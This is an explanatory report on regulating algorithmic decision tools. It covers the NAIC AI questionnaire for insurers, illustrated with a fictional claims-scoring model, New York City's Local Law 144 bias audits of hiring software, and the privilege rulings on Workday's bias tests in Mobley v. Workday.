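Suppose a home insurer buys ClaimSort, a fictional model that gives each water-damage claim a score from 0 to 100. The insurer automatically pays claims that score below 20 and sends those above 80 to its fraud investigators. Adjusters handle the rest, and they see the score and a suggested next step. Here is how the insurer might answer the exhibit's 15 questions.

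| Exhibit C asks for | The insurer's answer | Does it need the vendor? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Name and version | ClaimSort 4.2 | Yes, to confirm which version is running |
| 2. Use and purpose | Sorts water-damage claims for payment, handling or fraud review | No |
| 3. Type of model | "Other AI/ML" (decision trees) | Yes |
| 4. Implementation date | 3 February 2025 | No |
| 5. Who developed it | An outside vendor | No |
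| 6. Whether the insurer bought it or had it built, and can modify it | Bought; the insurer sets the cut-off scores but cannot change the model | No |
| 7. Risk classification | Moderate | No |
| 8. Risks to consumers | Genuine claims may go to fraud investigators, delaying payment | Partly, for known faults |
| 9. Limitations | Unsuitable for commercial property | Yes, to know what data trained it |
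| 10. Whether it automates, augments or supports decisions | Automates low-score payments and fraud referrals; augments adjusters' decisions | No |
| 11. Validation before launch, and tests for accuracy, drift and discrimination | Insurer ran 2,000 past claims before launch and reviews referrals monthly; vendor says it tested for discrimination | Partly, for the vendor's methods and results |
| 12. Date of last test | 14 September 2026 | Partly, for the vendor's own tests |
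| 13. Effect on financial statements, risk assessment or controls | Scores feed the estimate of unpaid claims | No |
| 14. Review for legal compliance | Lawyers reviewed it against claims-settlement law | Partly, to explain individual scores |
| 15. Past regulatory action over the insurer's use of the model | None | No |

The insurer can answer eight of the questions alone, but most of those are easy. It needs the vendor's help to answer questions about the model's limitations and much of the testing, and those are the answers a regulator would most want to check. Like a bank that buys its credit scores, the insurer can test the model on its own past cases but has to rely on the vendor's account of the data behind it.

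The insurer would also struggle to test for racial discrimination. Insurers often don't record customers' race, so a tester may have to infer it from surnames and addresses, and mistakes in that inference tend to make any gap look smaller. Suppose the model refers 10% of Black customers' claims and 5% of white customers' claims to investigators. If one in five people in each inferred group belongs to the other, and these mistakes are unrelated to the referrals, the insurer will measure rates of 9% and 6%, a ratio of 1.5 instead of the true ratio of 2.

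In Exhibit C, regulators ask the insurer to "discuss" its tests for unfair discrimination but set no measure, sample size or pass mark. Hilton reported in April that the NAIC has no formal definition of bias. One insurer might compare referral rates across 50,000 claims and another might only check that race wasn't an input, and both could write that they had tested for discrimination. An examiner would need to ask for the results to tell the two tests apart.

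An insurer can also learn little from the version number about how an update will affect customers. When the vendor replaces version 4.1 with 4.2, the insurer can run the same 2,000 past claims through both. If 110 of them take a different route, and 70 of those now go to investigators, the insurer knows the update will matter to customers. It can run this test before the update goes live only if its contract provides for notice and testing, and Imsirovic warned that such terms can be much harder for insurers to get than other controls.

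The insurer can also change the outcome without changing the model. If it lowers the fraud cut-off from 80 to 70, more customers will face investigation, but the first answer in the table will still be "ClaimSort 4.2". Imsirovic gave the regulators an example from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI. When the institute let leading models use ten times as much computing on simulated cyberattacks, their performance improved by 59% without retraining. He concluded that approving a model may not be the same as approving its deployment.

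Question 15 has a narrower gap because it covers only action against the insurer filling in the form. The insurer could truthfully answer "None" even if another state had just fined a competitor over its use of ClaimSort.

### Who decides what is high risk

The insurer sets the criteria for which models are high-risk. The first draft took the same approach, and Mayer Brown's *Big Data And Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group* (2025) described it as covering high-risk systems "as defined by the company". The insurer may also set the threshold for a "material" financial impact, unless the regulator specifies one.

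Suppose ClaimSort wrongly sends 400 genuine claims a year to investigators, and the claims average $6,000 each. That delays $2.4 million in payments to households that need the money to repair their homes. If the insurer considers only amounts above $10 million material, the model has no material financial impact despite these delays.

The questionnaire partly allows for this. Exhibit A includes a separate count of models with a direct consumer impact, with no dollar threshold, so ClaimSort would appear there and in the inventory. But the insurer has rated it "moderate", perhaps because adjusters review most claims. If so, the insurer has confused residual risk with inherent risk, because without the adjusters the model would decide every claim, which most people would call high-risk. This is why regulators using Version 5.0 ask for ratings of inherent risk. A regulator who spots the mistake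 in the inventory can still request Exhibit C for ClaimSort despite the "moderate" rating.

When a regulator examines an insurer, each model the insurer rates as high-risk may bring 15 more questions. An insurer that rates its models strictly therefore gets more work and looks riskier than one that rates them leniently, so the number of high-risk models is a poor way to compare insurers.

Insurers have similar latitude in labelling what a model does. Under the definitions, a model can have a direct consumer impact if it automates or augments decisions, but not if it only "supports" a person by providing information without suggesting a decision. An insurer might classify a chatbot that summarises claim files as support. If the summary omits a plumber's report that backs up the customer's account, the adjuster may reject a good claim even though the chatbot didn't suggest a decision. Imsirovic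 included claim summaries among the uses that need meaningful review by someone with enough information, time and authority to question the result.

There is a good argument for letting insurers set the financial threshold. A $10 million loss might ruin a small company but barely affect a large one, and insurers already calculate such thresholds for their accounts. This argument doesn't apply to customer harm, because a wrongly delayed claim hurts a family just as much whatever the insurer's size. Regulators could leave the financial threshold to insurers and define high consumer risk themselves.

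### What the industry objected to, and what changed

Insurers' trade groups opposed the pilot before it started. In a joint letter of December 2025, they complained that it was one-sided, had no set duration and might lead to penalties, as Hilton reported in *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks*. In *AI Systems Evaluation Tool 2.0* (2025), the American Council of Life Insurers asked for a more streamlined tool that protected confidentiality.

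The regulators replied in February that they would rely on their examination authority to keep answers confidential. They would also focus on insurers based in their own states, though each state would decide for itself, according to the NAIC's minutes. But some states later used the questionnaire outside regular examinations, so an insurer would need to check which law protected its answers. Foley & Lardner's *What To Do If You Receive an NAIC AI Systems Evaluation Tool* warned that taking part could also be compulsory in some states.

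In July 2026 the life insurers' council sent comments on version 4.0, which was used in the pilot. It wrote that the term "material financial impact" had caused companies significant confusion, and that it was unclear whether some questions were about a whole AI system or a single model inside it. It also wanted companies to be able to give several states the same answers.

Regulators accepted much of this. Version 5.0 defines an AI model separately from an AI system and states which one each count covers. It ties materiality to the handbook that financial examiners already use. An insurer can point to answers it has given another state, and regulators may accept those answers if they are still current. The new draft also instructs regulators to cite the laws that protect the insurer's answers. Exhibit A no longer includes legal and compliance work or services to insurance agents, two areas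 of business that the council wanted removed.

The council asked regulators to drop Exhibit D, which it called burdensome and of little regulatory value, or at least to limit it to high-risk systems. Regulators rejected both requests, but they simplified the form and let examiners leave out data types that don't suit the line of business.

The council had also wanted GLMs excluded because they are transparent and regulators already understand them. It cited an analysis by the European insurance regulator, which found that the risks of such models come mainly from governance and business practices. That seems a better argument for including them, since most of the questionnaire is about governance. A formula that charges more in certain postcodes can discriminate unfairly even if anyone can read it. The regulators kept GLMs but gave them their own columns in Exhibit A, so an examiner can set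 them aside. Law360's *NAIC Expands Insurer AI Evaluation Pilot To Machine Learning* presented the September changes as an expansion, although the council's July letter shows that insurers already thought version 4.0 could cover GLMs.

Other changes came from the states' experience with the pilot. The checklist now requires document names and page numbers, and the request for an inventory, previously only implied, is now explicit. Version 5.0 also adds questions about how insurers explain their models' decisions and oversee models that vendors developed.

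### What the pilot found

Regulators have mostly reported what they learned from the pilot about the questionnaire. Companies found definitions confusing, some requests were unclear, and one form did not suit every examination. Regulators have not published how many insurers tested for discrimination, how many found it, or how many could get test results from their vendors.

The way the regulators ran the pilot would make such figures hard to interpret. In December 2025, before they had settled its structure, Hilton reported that ten insurers were due to take part. States mostly approached companies based in their own state, according to Bressler's *Technological Advancements Are Top of Mind at the NAIC* (2026). Some added the questions to an examination they had already planned, others sent them separately, and all were free to change them. This was a reasonable way to improve a questionnaire,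 but the insurers weren't a representative sample.

That leaves little firm evidence about how many insurers test their models. People attribute to an NAIC survey the figure that nearly a third of health insurers do not regularly test for bias. The papers published with version 5.0 do not repeat it, so it is best treated as unconfirmed. Even an accurate figure would depend on what each company counted as "regularly" and as a test. Question 12 of Exhibit C, on the date of the last test, would leave companies less room for favorable interpretation.

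The regulators planned to revise the questionnaire twice more before considering version 7.0 for adoption at their autumn meeting in Dallas. The NAIC's *2026 Charges* lists public discussions on 8 October and 2 November. The NAIC's *2026 Fall National Meeting* (2026), a tentative agenda, put the working group's session on 16 November and its parent committee's on 17 November. In early December, it was still unclear whether they had adopted the questionnaire.

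### Going to the vendors directly

A separate NAIC group has been working on the problem that ClaimSort's buyer faced. In December 2025 it released for comment a risk-based framework for regulating vendors of outside data and models, according to Foley & Lardner's *NAIC Fall Meeting Update* (2025). Version 5.0 borrows from the framework's definition of a third party and calls the framework the "Third Party Registration Framework", which suggests that vendors would register with regulators.

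Direct oversight of vendors could avoid a lot of repeated work. If 30 insurers use ClaimSort, each must now ask the vendor about its training data and discrimination tests, and each may get a different answer or none. A regulator could ask once and would have more leverage than a small customer. It could also more easily notice that 30 insurers depended on the same model, which, as Imsirovic pointed out, no single insurer can see. Each insurer would still have to test the model on its own claims, because the vendor doesn't choose the cut-off scores or know how adjusters use them.

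Two of the pilot states have also started work of their own. California is surveying insurers about their use of AI, with answers due by 30 December, and will hold a public workshop on 15 December that covers insurers' responsibility for vendors' technology, according to Insurance Journal's *California Seeks Insurer Input on AI Use, Public Workshop Planned* (2026). Connecticut has gone further by proposing that insurers keep testing the AI they use in underwriting and claims and have a way to halt actions that nobody authorised, Rodriguez (2026) reported on 4 December in *Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims*. The proposal would require an insurer to test its claims model, whereas the NAIC's questionnaire only requires it to report whether it does.

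## New York City's compulsory bias audits of hiring software

Since 2023, New York City has required employers that screen job applicants with certain software to have it audited for bias. Under Local Law 144, an independent auditor must calculate how often the software favours people of each sex and race, and the employer must publish the figures on its website. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) describes the city as the first jurisdiction in the world to mandate bias audits for commercial algorithms. Because the results are public, researchers have been able to check what a compulsory AI audit produces.

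### What an employer must do

The New York City Council's *Local Law 144* (2021) covers "automated employment decision tools". These use machine learning, statistics or AI to give each candidate a score, category or recommendation, and they substantially assist or replace a person's judgement about whom to hire or promote. The law can cover software that ranks résumés to decide who gets an interview, even if a manager makes the final choice, but it doesn't cover software that looks for people who haven't yet applied.

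Before using such a tool, an employer needs a bias audit less than a year old and a published summary of the results. At least ten business days in advance, it must also tell candidates who live in the city that it will use the tool and which qualifications or characteristics the tool assesses. The notice must explain how to request an alternative selection process, but the employer doesn't have to offer one, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023).

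The summary must give the date of the audit, the source of the data and the date the employer began using the tool. For each group, it must show the number of applicants and the results. It must also state how many people the auditor left out because their sex or race was unknown. The employer can keep the full audit report private.

An employer that breaks the law faces a penalty of up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of use counts as a separate violation. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year, which is 365 days at $1,500. That figure excludes missed notices, which the law also treats as separate violations.

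Most employers rent these tools from vendors, but the employer alone must have them audited. A vendor may arrange an audit for its customers to use, according to *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), an FAQ from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection.

### Who can be the auditor

The department's rule disqualifies anyone who helped to develop, distribute or use the tool from auditing it. It also disqualifies anyone who works for the employer or vendor during the audit, or has a direct or material indirect financial interest in either. Beyond that, an auditor only has to be capable of objective and impartial judgement. The department keeps no list of approved auditors.

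These tests exclude a company's own internal auditors, who may have the best access to its data, but admit outsiders with no particular qualification. Unlike an accountant who signs an attestation, a bias auditor needs no licence and so may have none to lose. The vendor can also choose the auditor, so the city evidently doesn't regard the fee as a disqualifying interest. The ban on employment covers only the period of the audit, so an auditor could take a job with the vendor within a month of examining its tool.

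### How to calculate an impact ratio

If the tool decides who advances, the auditor first calculates each group's selection rate, which is the number of people in the group who advance divided by the number who applied. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. If 50 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women advance, the women's impact ratio is 0.42 ÷ 0.50, or 0.84. The most selected group, in this case men, always has an impact ratio of 1.00.

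Other tools give each candidate a score and leave the employer to choose the cut-off. For these, the auditor calculates each group's scoring rate, which is the share of the group that scores above the median of the whole sample. The auditor then divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate.

The median score may be far from the employer's cut-off. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply and 50 of each score above the median, which gives an impact ratio of 1.00. If the employer interviews only the top 20, and 15 of those are men, the selection rates are 15% and 5% and the ratio is 0.33. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) therefore recommends that auditors measure gaps across the whole range of scores.

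The auditor must calculate the impact ratio for each sex, each race or ethnicity, and each combination of the two. The worked example in the Rules of the City of New York's *Bias Audit* section has 23 ratios. The tool selected 7 of the 17 Native American women, which gave them the lowest ratio, 0.789. Selecting one more would have raised it to 0.90. An auditor may omit the ratio for a group that makes up less than 2% of the data, as these women do, but must explain why and still publish the group's size and selection rate.

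### The four-fifths rule

Readers of these audits usually compare the ratios with 0.8. That number comes from US federal guidelines on employee selection, which generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal job discrimination law, has called the four-fifths rule "merely a rule of thumb". A ratio below 0.8 is a reason to ask whether the tool measures something the job requires, but discrimination is still possible when the ratio is higher.

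The four-fifths rule ignores sample size. With 100 people in each group, the gap between 50 and 42 could easily be due to chance, since a tool that treated men and women alike would produce a gap at least that large more than a quarter of the time. With 10,000 people in each group, chance could not plausibly explain the same ratio of 0.84, but the tool would still satisfy the rule.

Local Law 144 doesn't require a tool to reach a ratio of 0.8 or any other threshold. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection confirms that employers don't have to take any specific action because of an audit's results. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.30, keep using the tool and still comply fully with the law. It would break the law if it failed to notify candidates, even with a ratio of 0.95.

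Other laws against discrimination still apply. The consumer department refers complaints about discrimination to the city's Commission on Human Rights, and Local Law 144 leaves applicants free to sue. Federal protection looks less certain. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, writes in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that the Trump administration is attacking disparate-impact doctrine, which covers practices that create unfair barriers for a group even if the employer didn't intend them to. If federal agencies bring fewer disparate-impact cases, a low ratio will probably matter mainly to private claimants and to state and city authorities.

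### Forty applicants of unknown sex

An impact ratio covers only people whose sex or race the employer knows. Suppose 40 more people in the example above had applied without stating their sex. The auditor must publish their number but leave them out of the calculation, so the ratio stays at 0.84. If all 40 were women and none advanced, the women's selection rate would be 42 ÷ 140, or 30%, and the ratio would fall to 0.60. If they all advanced instead, the rate would be 82 ÷ 140, or about 59%, and women would be the most selected group.

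If a tool selected *s* of the *n* known members of a group, and the group of *x* other applicants is unknown, the group's true selection rate lies between *s* ÷ (*n* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*) ÷ (*n* + *x*). Gerchick and colleagues calculated these limits for the audits that disclosed how many applicants' groups were unknown, and divided them by the published rate of the most selected group. They found that 70% of the impact ratios could be below 0.8.

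That is a worst case, since it puts every missing person in the same group, which the researchers acknowledge is unlikely. They also tested a milder assumption, that the missing people were divided among the groups in the same proportions as everyone else. In the example, 20 of the 40 missing people would then be women. If none of those women advanced and the men's rate stayed at 50%, the ratio would be 0.70. Under this assumption, 28% of the published ratios could still be below 0.8.

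Missing data is common in these audits. In 83% of the audits Gerchick and colleagues studied, the employer did not know the sex or race of some applicants, and several audits left out far more people than they included. Even the city's worked example leaves out 250 people. It gives Black applicants a ratio of 0.84, which would drop to 0.51 if all 250 were Black and the tool had rejected them.

The city forbids auditors to infer the sex or race of applicants who don't report it. This avoids the errors insurers face when they infer race from surnames and addresses, but it means the audit describes only the applicants who chose to answer. Gerchick and colleagues suggest that auditors publish a range for each ratio, along with the selection rate of applicants who gave no demographic details.

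### What 116 audits contained

Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours searching the websites of employers, vendors and auditors for every bias audit published between July 2023 and early November 2024. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, counting the results for one tool and one type of job as one audit. Two of the six researchers, Gerchick and Gutiérrez, work for the American Civil Liberties Union, which campaigns on discrimination in hiring, but the team published its data and code so others could check the results.

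At least one impact ratio was below 0.8 in 53% of the audits. An audit contains many ratios, so this can be consistent with the earlier study by Wright's team, which found that 96% of the 386 ratios in 13 different reports were above 0.8. If 4% of all ratios are below 0.8 and an audit has 20 independent ratios, the chance that at least one is below 0.8 is 1 − 0.96²⁰, or 56%. All the low ratios that Gerchick and colleagues found involved race, alone or combined with sex, so none came from comparing men with women overall.

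It was often unclear whose applicants the figures described. Three-quarters of the reports used historical data, meaning records of real candidates, but the city lets an auditor pool records from every employer that uses the tool. Suppose ten employers each have 100 male and 100 female applicants. Nine of them advance 50 of each, and the tenth advances 50 men and 20 women. The tenth employer's own ratio is 0.40, but it may publish the pooled ratio of 0.94 as long as it gave the auditor its own records.

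Pooling may also explain why different employers sometimes published identical figures. The researchers think JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington probably posted results from the same analyses of HireVue's hiring software. The rules allow this, but applicants can't tell from such a report how the software treats people at the company they are applying to.

Another 16% of the reports used test data, which is any data that doesn't come from real use of the tool. The city allows it when there are too few real records for a "statistically significant" audit, but it has never defined that phrase or set standards for the test data. Some audits used randomly generated scores, which average about the same for every group, so the resulting ratios don't measure anything about the tool. In the remaining 9% of reports, the researchers couldn't identify the type of data.

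The audits also had simpler faults. The law requires the date when the employer started using the tool, but the researchers could not find it in 86% of the audits. More than half contained an impact ratio above 1, which is impossible if the auditor divides by the highest rate, as the city's definition requires. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants, and the researchers found no published case of it failing a tool.

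The researchers could find 2024 renewals for only 13 of the 25 audit reports from 2023. Some of the other employers may have broken the law by using the tool with an out-of-date audit, but others may have dropped the tool or moved the report.

### Why a missing audit proves little

Wright and colleagues faced the same uncertainty on a larger scale. About five months after enforcement began, 155 student investigators acted as job seekers and searched the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers (about 5%) and notices to candidates from 13 (about 3%).

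The study doesn't show that 95% of the employers were breaking the law. The researchers coined the term "null compliance" for cases in which an outsider finds no sign that a company has complied and can't tell whether it had to. They list seven possible explanations for a missing document, with different legal consequences.

| What the employer may be doing | Is it breaking the law? |
|---|---|
| It uses no tool of this kind | No |
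| It uses one but hasn't heard of the law | Yes |
| It uses hiring software but has decided that the law doesn't cover it | Only if it is wrong |
| It accepts that the law applies and is waiting for an auditor | Yes, if it is already using the tool |
| It has had an audit done but is withholding the results | Yes, if it is using the tool |
| It sends its notices by email or post | No, but it must still publish the audit summary |
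| It has posted the documents where few people would find them | Possibly, because the audit summary must be conspicuous |

Null compliance can also make the published audits misleading. If employers with poor results are more likely to withhold them, the published ratios will make the tools look fairer than they are. Researchers can't measure the size of this distortion without access to the unpublished audits.

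### Employers' and auditors' difficulties

Much of the uncertainty comes from the definition of a covered tool. Under the city's rule, a tool "substantially assists" a decision only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Proskauer, a law firm that advises employers, concludes that the law probably covers a tool only if its output is the only factor or the most significant one.

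Two employers can use the same software and have different duties. An employer that gives the software's score a weight of 40%, and the interview and experience 30% each, needs an audit. One that gives the score 30% and the other two factors 35% each doesn't, unless it uses the score to overrule them. Each employer decides whether it needs an audit, and outsiders can't see the weights.

Employers had some reason to be confused. The city revised its proposed rule twice before adopting it in April 2023. Ray, Sislak and Freedberg point out in *NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection Issues Guidance on AI Regulations* that the department published its answers to common questions two business days before enforcement began. An employer that took legal advice and concluded that its tool fell outside the law may have been acting in good faith.

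In interviews that Gerchick and colleagues cite, auditors said they had serious difficulty getting the records they felt they needed, and they worried that vague rules would let less scrupulous companies choose flattering data. Employers and their auditors, like banks and insurers that buy their models, typically can't see the vendor's training data or the tool's inner workings, according to Wright and colleagues, so they may be unable to explain a low ratio.

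An employer must pay for an audit every year unless the vendor pays or several customers share one. Publishing the results may cost the employer more, because a low ratio on a public website could help an applicant sue. Wright and colleagues note that no federal body has promised to protect employers who publish a low ratio to comply with a local law. A discrimination case can cost far more than the city's maximum penalty, so an employer with bad results has a financial reason not to publish them. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) suggests that employers consider having outside lawyers carry out a "privileged review" of their existing audits. Employers could try to keep that review from the other side in court.

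Gerchick and colleagues propose that employers register each audit with the city before using the tool, and that the city publish all the audits in one place. That would make audits easier to find and harder to replace unnoticed. It would do little to catch employers that wrongly decide they are exempt, unless they also had to register that decision and their reasons.

### How the city enforced the law

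In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review that called the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective". The city's consumer department had checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations among the same companies.

These concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how companies posted the results, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Timko and Schmidt's firm, DCI Consulting, has a stake in the subject because it produced a fifth of the reports in Gerchick and colleagues' collection.

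One company could account for several of the 17 potential violations, so they don't show that 17 of the 32 companies broke the law. The department chose the 32 from lists of companies that had already published audits. Those companies presumably try harder than most to comply, so the count can't be used to estimate how many employers in the city do. The finding is better evidence about the department's own reviews, which missed nearly everything that a second reader noticed in the same documents. The Comptroller also found that the department had not followed its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office when it judged possible violations.

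The department had relied mainly on complaints and received few. When the Comptroller's staff tested the city's 311 helpline, 75% of their calls about hiring tools never reached the department. The helpline told one caller to take the complaint to the employer. Applicants may also not know that software screened them, particularly if the employer illegally sent no notice. The low number of complaints is therefore poor evidence that employers comply.

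The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route and track complaints properly, check whether employers renew their audits each year, and ask for interviews and demonstrations of the tools. It declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about, or to investigate all 17 potential violations the Comptroller had identified.

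Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gave the department no power to investigate proactively, but the Comptroller concluded that the department had this power and rarely used it.

### What changed in 2026

In 2026 the department gained a more aggressive commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a client alert from November, reports that Mayor Zohran Mamdani expanded the department's budget and staff, and that it now has a Research and Analytics Division for complex investigations. The law firm advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools and to decide in advance who will respond if the department calls and what records to preserve.

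Hiring software competes for this attention with personalised pricing, hidden fees and subscriptions that are hard to cancel. But in a speech in the autumn, Levine set out a strategy for AI that emphasises enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*. Local Law 144 would be an obvious candidate. Meanwhile, the New York City Council's *Local Law 25* (2026) orders a study of how algorithmic and automated employment decision tools affect employees.

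It is less clear how much of this has reached employers. In August, Cunningham and Witt (2026), who advise companies on employment law, still singled out the Comptroller's review as the development to watch under Local Law 144, which suggests that no penalty had yet drawn as much attention. Levine took over after the department had answered the Comptroller, and he could reverse its refusal to look for violations unless someone complains. If he does not, the extra staff will mostly examine employers that have already published an audit, and those that publish nothing will face little risk until an applicant complains.

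## Whether a company can keep its bias tests secret: the Workday lawsuit

New York City makes employers publish a summary of their bias audits. Elsewhere, a company can usually keep its tests secret until someone sues and asks to see them. In *Mobley v. Workday*, job applicants suing a large vendor of hiring software asked to see its bias tests, and in May 2026 a federal court in California denied their request.

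### What the applicants claim

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and got none. In February 2023 he sued Workday rather than the employers. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, he alleged that some rejections arrived within an hour of his application and outside business hours, which suggested that no person had read it. He and the applicants who later joined him claim disparate impact, meaning that Workday's software screened out disproportionately many applicants who were Black, female, disabled, or aged 40 and over, whether or not the company intended it.

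Workday's main defence is that its customers do the hiring. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin rejected the theory that Workday was an employment agency and dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination, but she let the applicants argue that Workday was the employers' agent. On that theory, an employer that lets software reject or advance candidates has delegated part of its hiring to the vendor, and the vendor can be liable for how it does that work. Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* notes that the ruling relied heavily on how much the AI allegedly decided by itself. A vendor whose product only stored applications would therefore face less risk of liability.

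In May 2025 Lin preliminarily certified a collective action for the age claims, which lets people in a similar position opt in to one lawsuit. More than 15,000 people have joined. Mobley had to clear only a "low bar", according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025). He cleared it by alleging that employers' use of Workday's AI to score, sort, rank or screen applicants amounted to a single policy. Courts look more closely once the two sides have exchanged evidence and the defendant asks to break up the collective, according to Labor and Employment Law Insights (2025).

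On 22 June 2026 Lin ruled on Workday's latest motion to dismiss. In such a motion, the defendant argues that the plaintiff has no claim even if everything in the complaint is true (Bussing, *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*). Lin let the California claims go ahead because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its California headquarters (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*). Under California law, a vendor can be directly liable for its own part in hiring. Lin also let one applicant argue that the software infers disability from signs such as medical leave. She dismissed an Asian American applicant's race claim, and a theory that Workday was liable as an employer for using the tools on its own applicants, because the plaintiffs had added both without permission.

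No court has decided whether Workday's software discriminates, or whether Workday would be liable if it did. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reports that in July Workday failed to get permission for an immediate appeal on whether applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age discrimination law. On 10 November Workday asked Judge Lin to break up the age collective and to reject the plaintiffs' request for wider classes covering race, sex, age and disability. She will hear both motions on 9 March 2027, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026).

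Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI features scored most of the people who joined the lawsuit, and that the plaintiffs describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and the nearly 500 that had not. This similarity may help Workday show that the plaintiffs can't tell who was affected, but it is weak evidence about bias. Most people who join such a lawsuit didn't get the job, so their accounts would look alike even if the software had rejected older applicants twice as often as younger ones. Testing for bias would require comparing rejection rates by age across all applicants, and the plaintiffs have struggled to get that data.

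### What the court let Workday withhold

The plaintiffs wanted the data, code and results from Workday's own bias tests. On 29 May 2026, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler, who handles disputes over evidence in the case, accepted that the tests were relevant but held that attorney-client privilege protected the data, code and results.

Under this privilege, a court will not normally force a client or lawyer to reveal what they told each other in confidence, provided the client was seeking legal advice. The privilege does not cover the underlying facts. If a driver tells her lawyer that she was doing 50 in a 30 zone, the other side can't ask what she told the lawyer, but it can still ask how fast she was driving.

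The plaintiffs argued that test results are facts, like the driver's speed, and that code written by data scientists isn't a conversation with a lawyer. Houston Harbaugh's *The Black Box Stays Partially Closed* explains that Beeler found a 2004 ruling from Georgia more helpful. That court held that raw data is not privileged, but that a lawyer's choices about what to compile and how to analyse it can be, because they may reveal the lawyer's thinking. For example, if a lawyer tested only how the software treats sales applicants over 55, an opponent who saw the test data could guess which claim worried her.

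Workday supported its case with a detailed declaration from an in-house lawyer, who said that the company's lawyers had chosen the data and directed the tests, that the purpose was to obtain legal advice, and that Workday had not given the material to any regulator. Workday had also restricted access to people who needed the tests for that advice.

The purpose matters because companies have to test their products anyway. If a lawyer's involvement were enough, a company could hide almost any unwelcome engineering record by putting a lawyer in charge of it. Favro, in *AI Governance*, contrasts Workday with a copyright case against OpenAI, in which the court treated a spreadsheet of AI prompts and outputs as a business document even though lawyers were apparently involved. A document prepared for a regulator is similarly hard to keep secret, because the company made it to satisfy someone other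 than its lawyer.

Beeler's reasoning fits the choice of data better than the results, because a ratio of 0.75 reveals little about what a lawyer was thinking. The usual reply to this objection is that the other side can get the raw data and calculate the ratio itself, but Beeler's next ruling made that harder.

The plaintiffs had also asked Workday for its customers' applicant data. Under federal rules, a party must produce only what it possesses or controls. Maatman and colleagues' *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* reports that Beeler found Workday did not control the data, because it had no legal right to obtain it on demand. Customers own the data under Workday's standard contract, and they can go to court to stop a disclosure. The plaintiffs had subpoenaed some of these customers, but several replied that Workday should provide the data. Beeler encouraged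 the parties to reach an agreement. In November, Workday argued that the plaintiffs' expert had not analysed age, because the data obtained so far contained no ages.

The plaintiffs did win access to Workday's filings about its own workforce. Workday uses the same AI tools to hire its own staff, so Beeler considered the filings relevant to whether the company knew of possible disparities. They include EEO-1 reports, in which US employers count their staff by sex, race and type of job. These reports don't cover applicants or ages, so they are a poor substitute for the missing data.

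On 24 June Lin upheld the order, calling it "well-reasoned". She reviewed it for clear error, and no other court has to follow it.

### How a company can lose the privilege

The plaintiffs also argued that Workday had waived its privilege by advertising its bias testing in a public "AI Fact Sheet". Beeler disagreed, because Workday had disclosed only that the tests existed, and had done so outside the lawsuit. She also wasn't persuaded by the argument that Workday had shown its 2023 tests of one feature to an outside auditor. Another judge might not agree, because disclosure to outsiders is one of the most common ways to lose privilege.

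The answer would probably have been different if Workday had told the court that its tests found no bias. A party can't rely on the favourable part of a confidential analysis and hide the rest. Houston Harbaugh advises companies never to use a test's conclusions in their defence unless they are willing to produce the data. Workday's November arguments avoid this problem. They concern who was scored and who made the hiring decisions, and Workday can make them without mentioning its tests.

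A vendor can therefore advertise its bias testing and still refuse to show a court the results, so a customer who reads in a brochure that the vendor tests for bias learns little about the product.

### Choosing between a secret test and a useful one

A compliance team has to decide what a test is for before running it.

| | Test for legal advice | Test for compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the data? | Lawyers | Compliance staff or an auditor |
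| Who sees the results? | Lawyers and the experts helping them | Also engineers, managers and internal audit |
| Can the company show it to regulators, customers or a jury? | Only by risking the privilege | Yes |
| Can people suing the company get it? | Probably not | Probably |
| Can the mitigation record cite it? | Not safely | Yes |

Suppose an employer finds in March that its software advances applicants over 40 at 0.70 times the rate of younger ones. The employer changes the settings, and a retest in May gives a ratio of 0.93. If these were compliance tests, the employer can show that it looked for the problem and corrected it within two months. But an applicant rejected in February can use the March result as evidence that the software was screening out older people. If the tests were privileged, the applicant will probably never see the March result, but the employer can't safely use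 the May result either.

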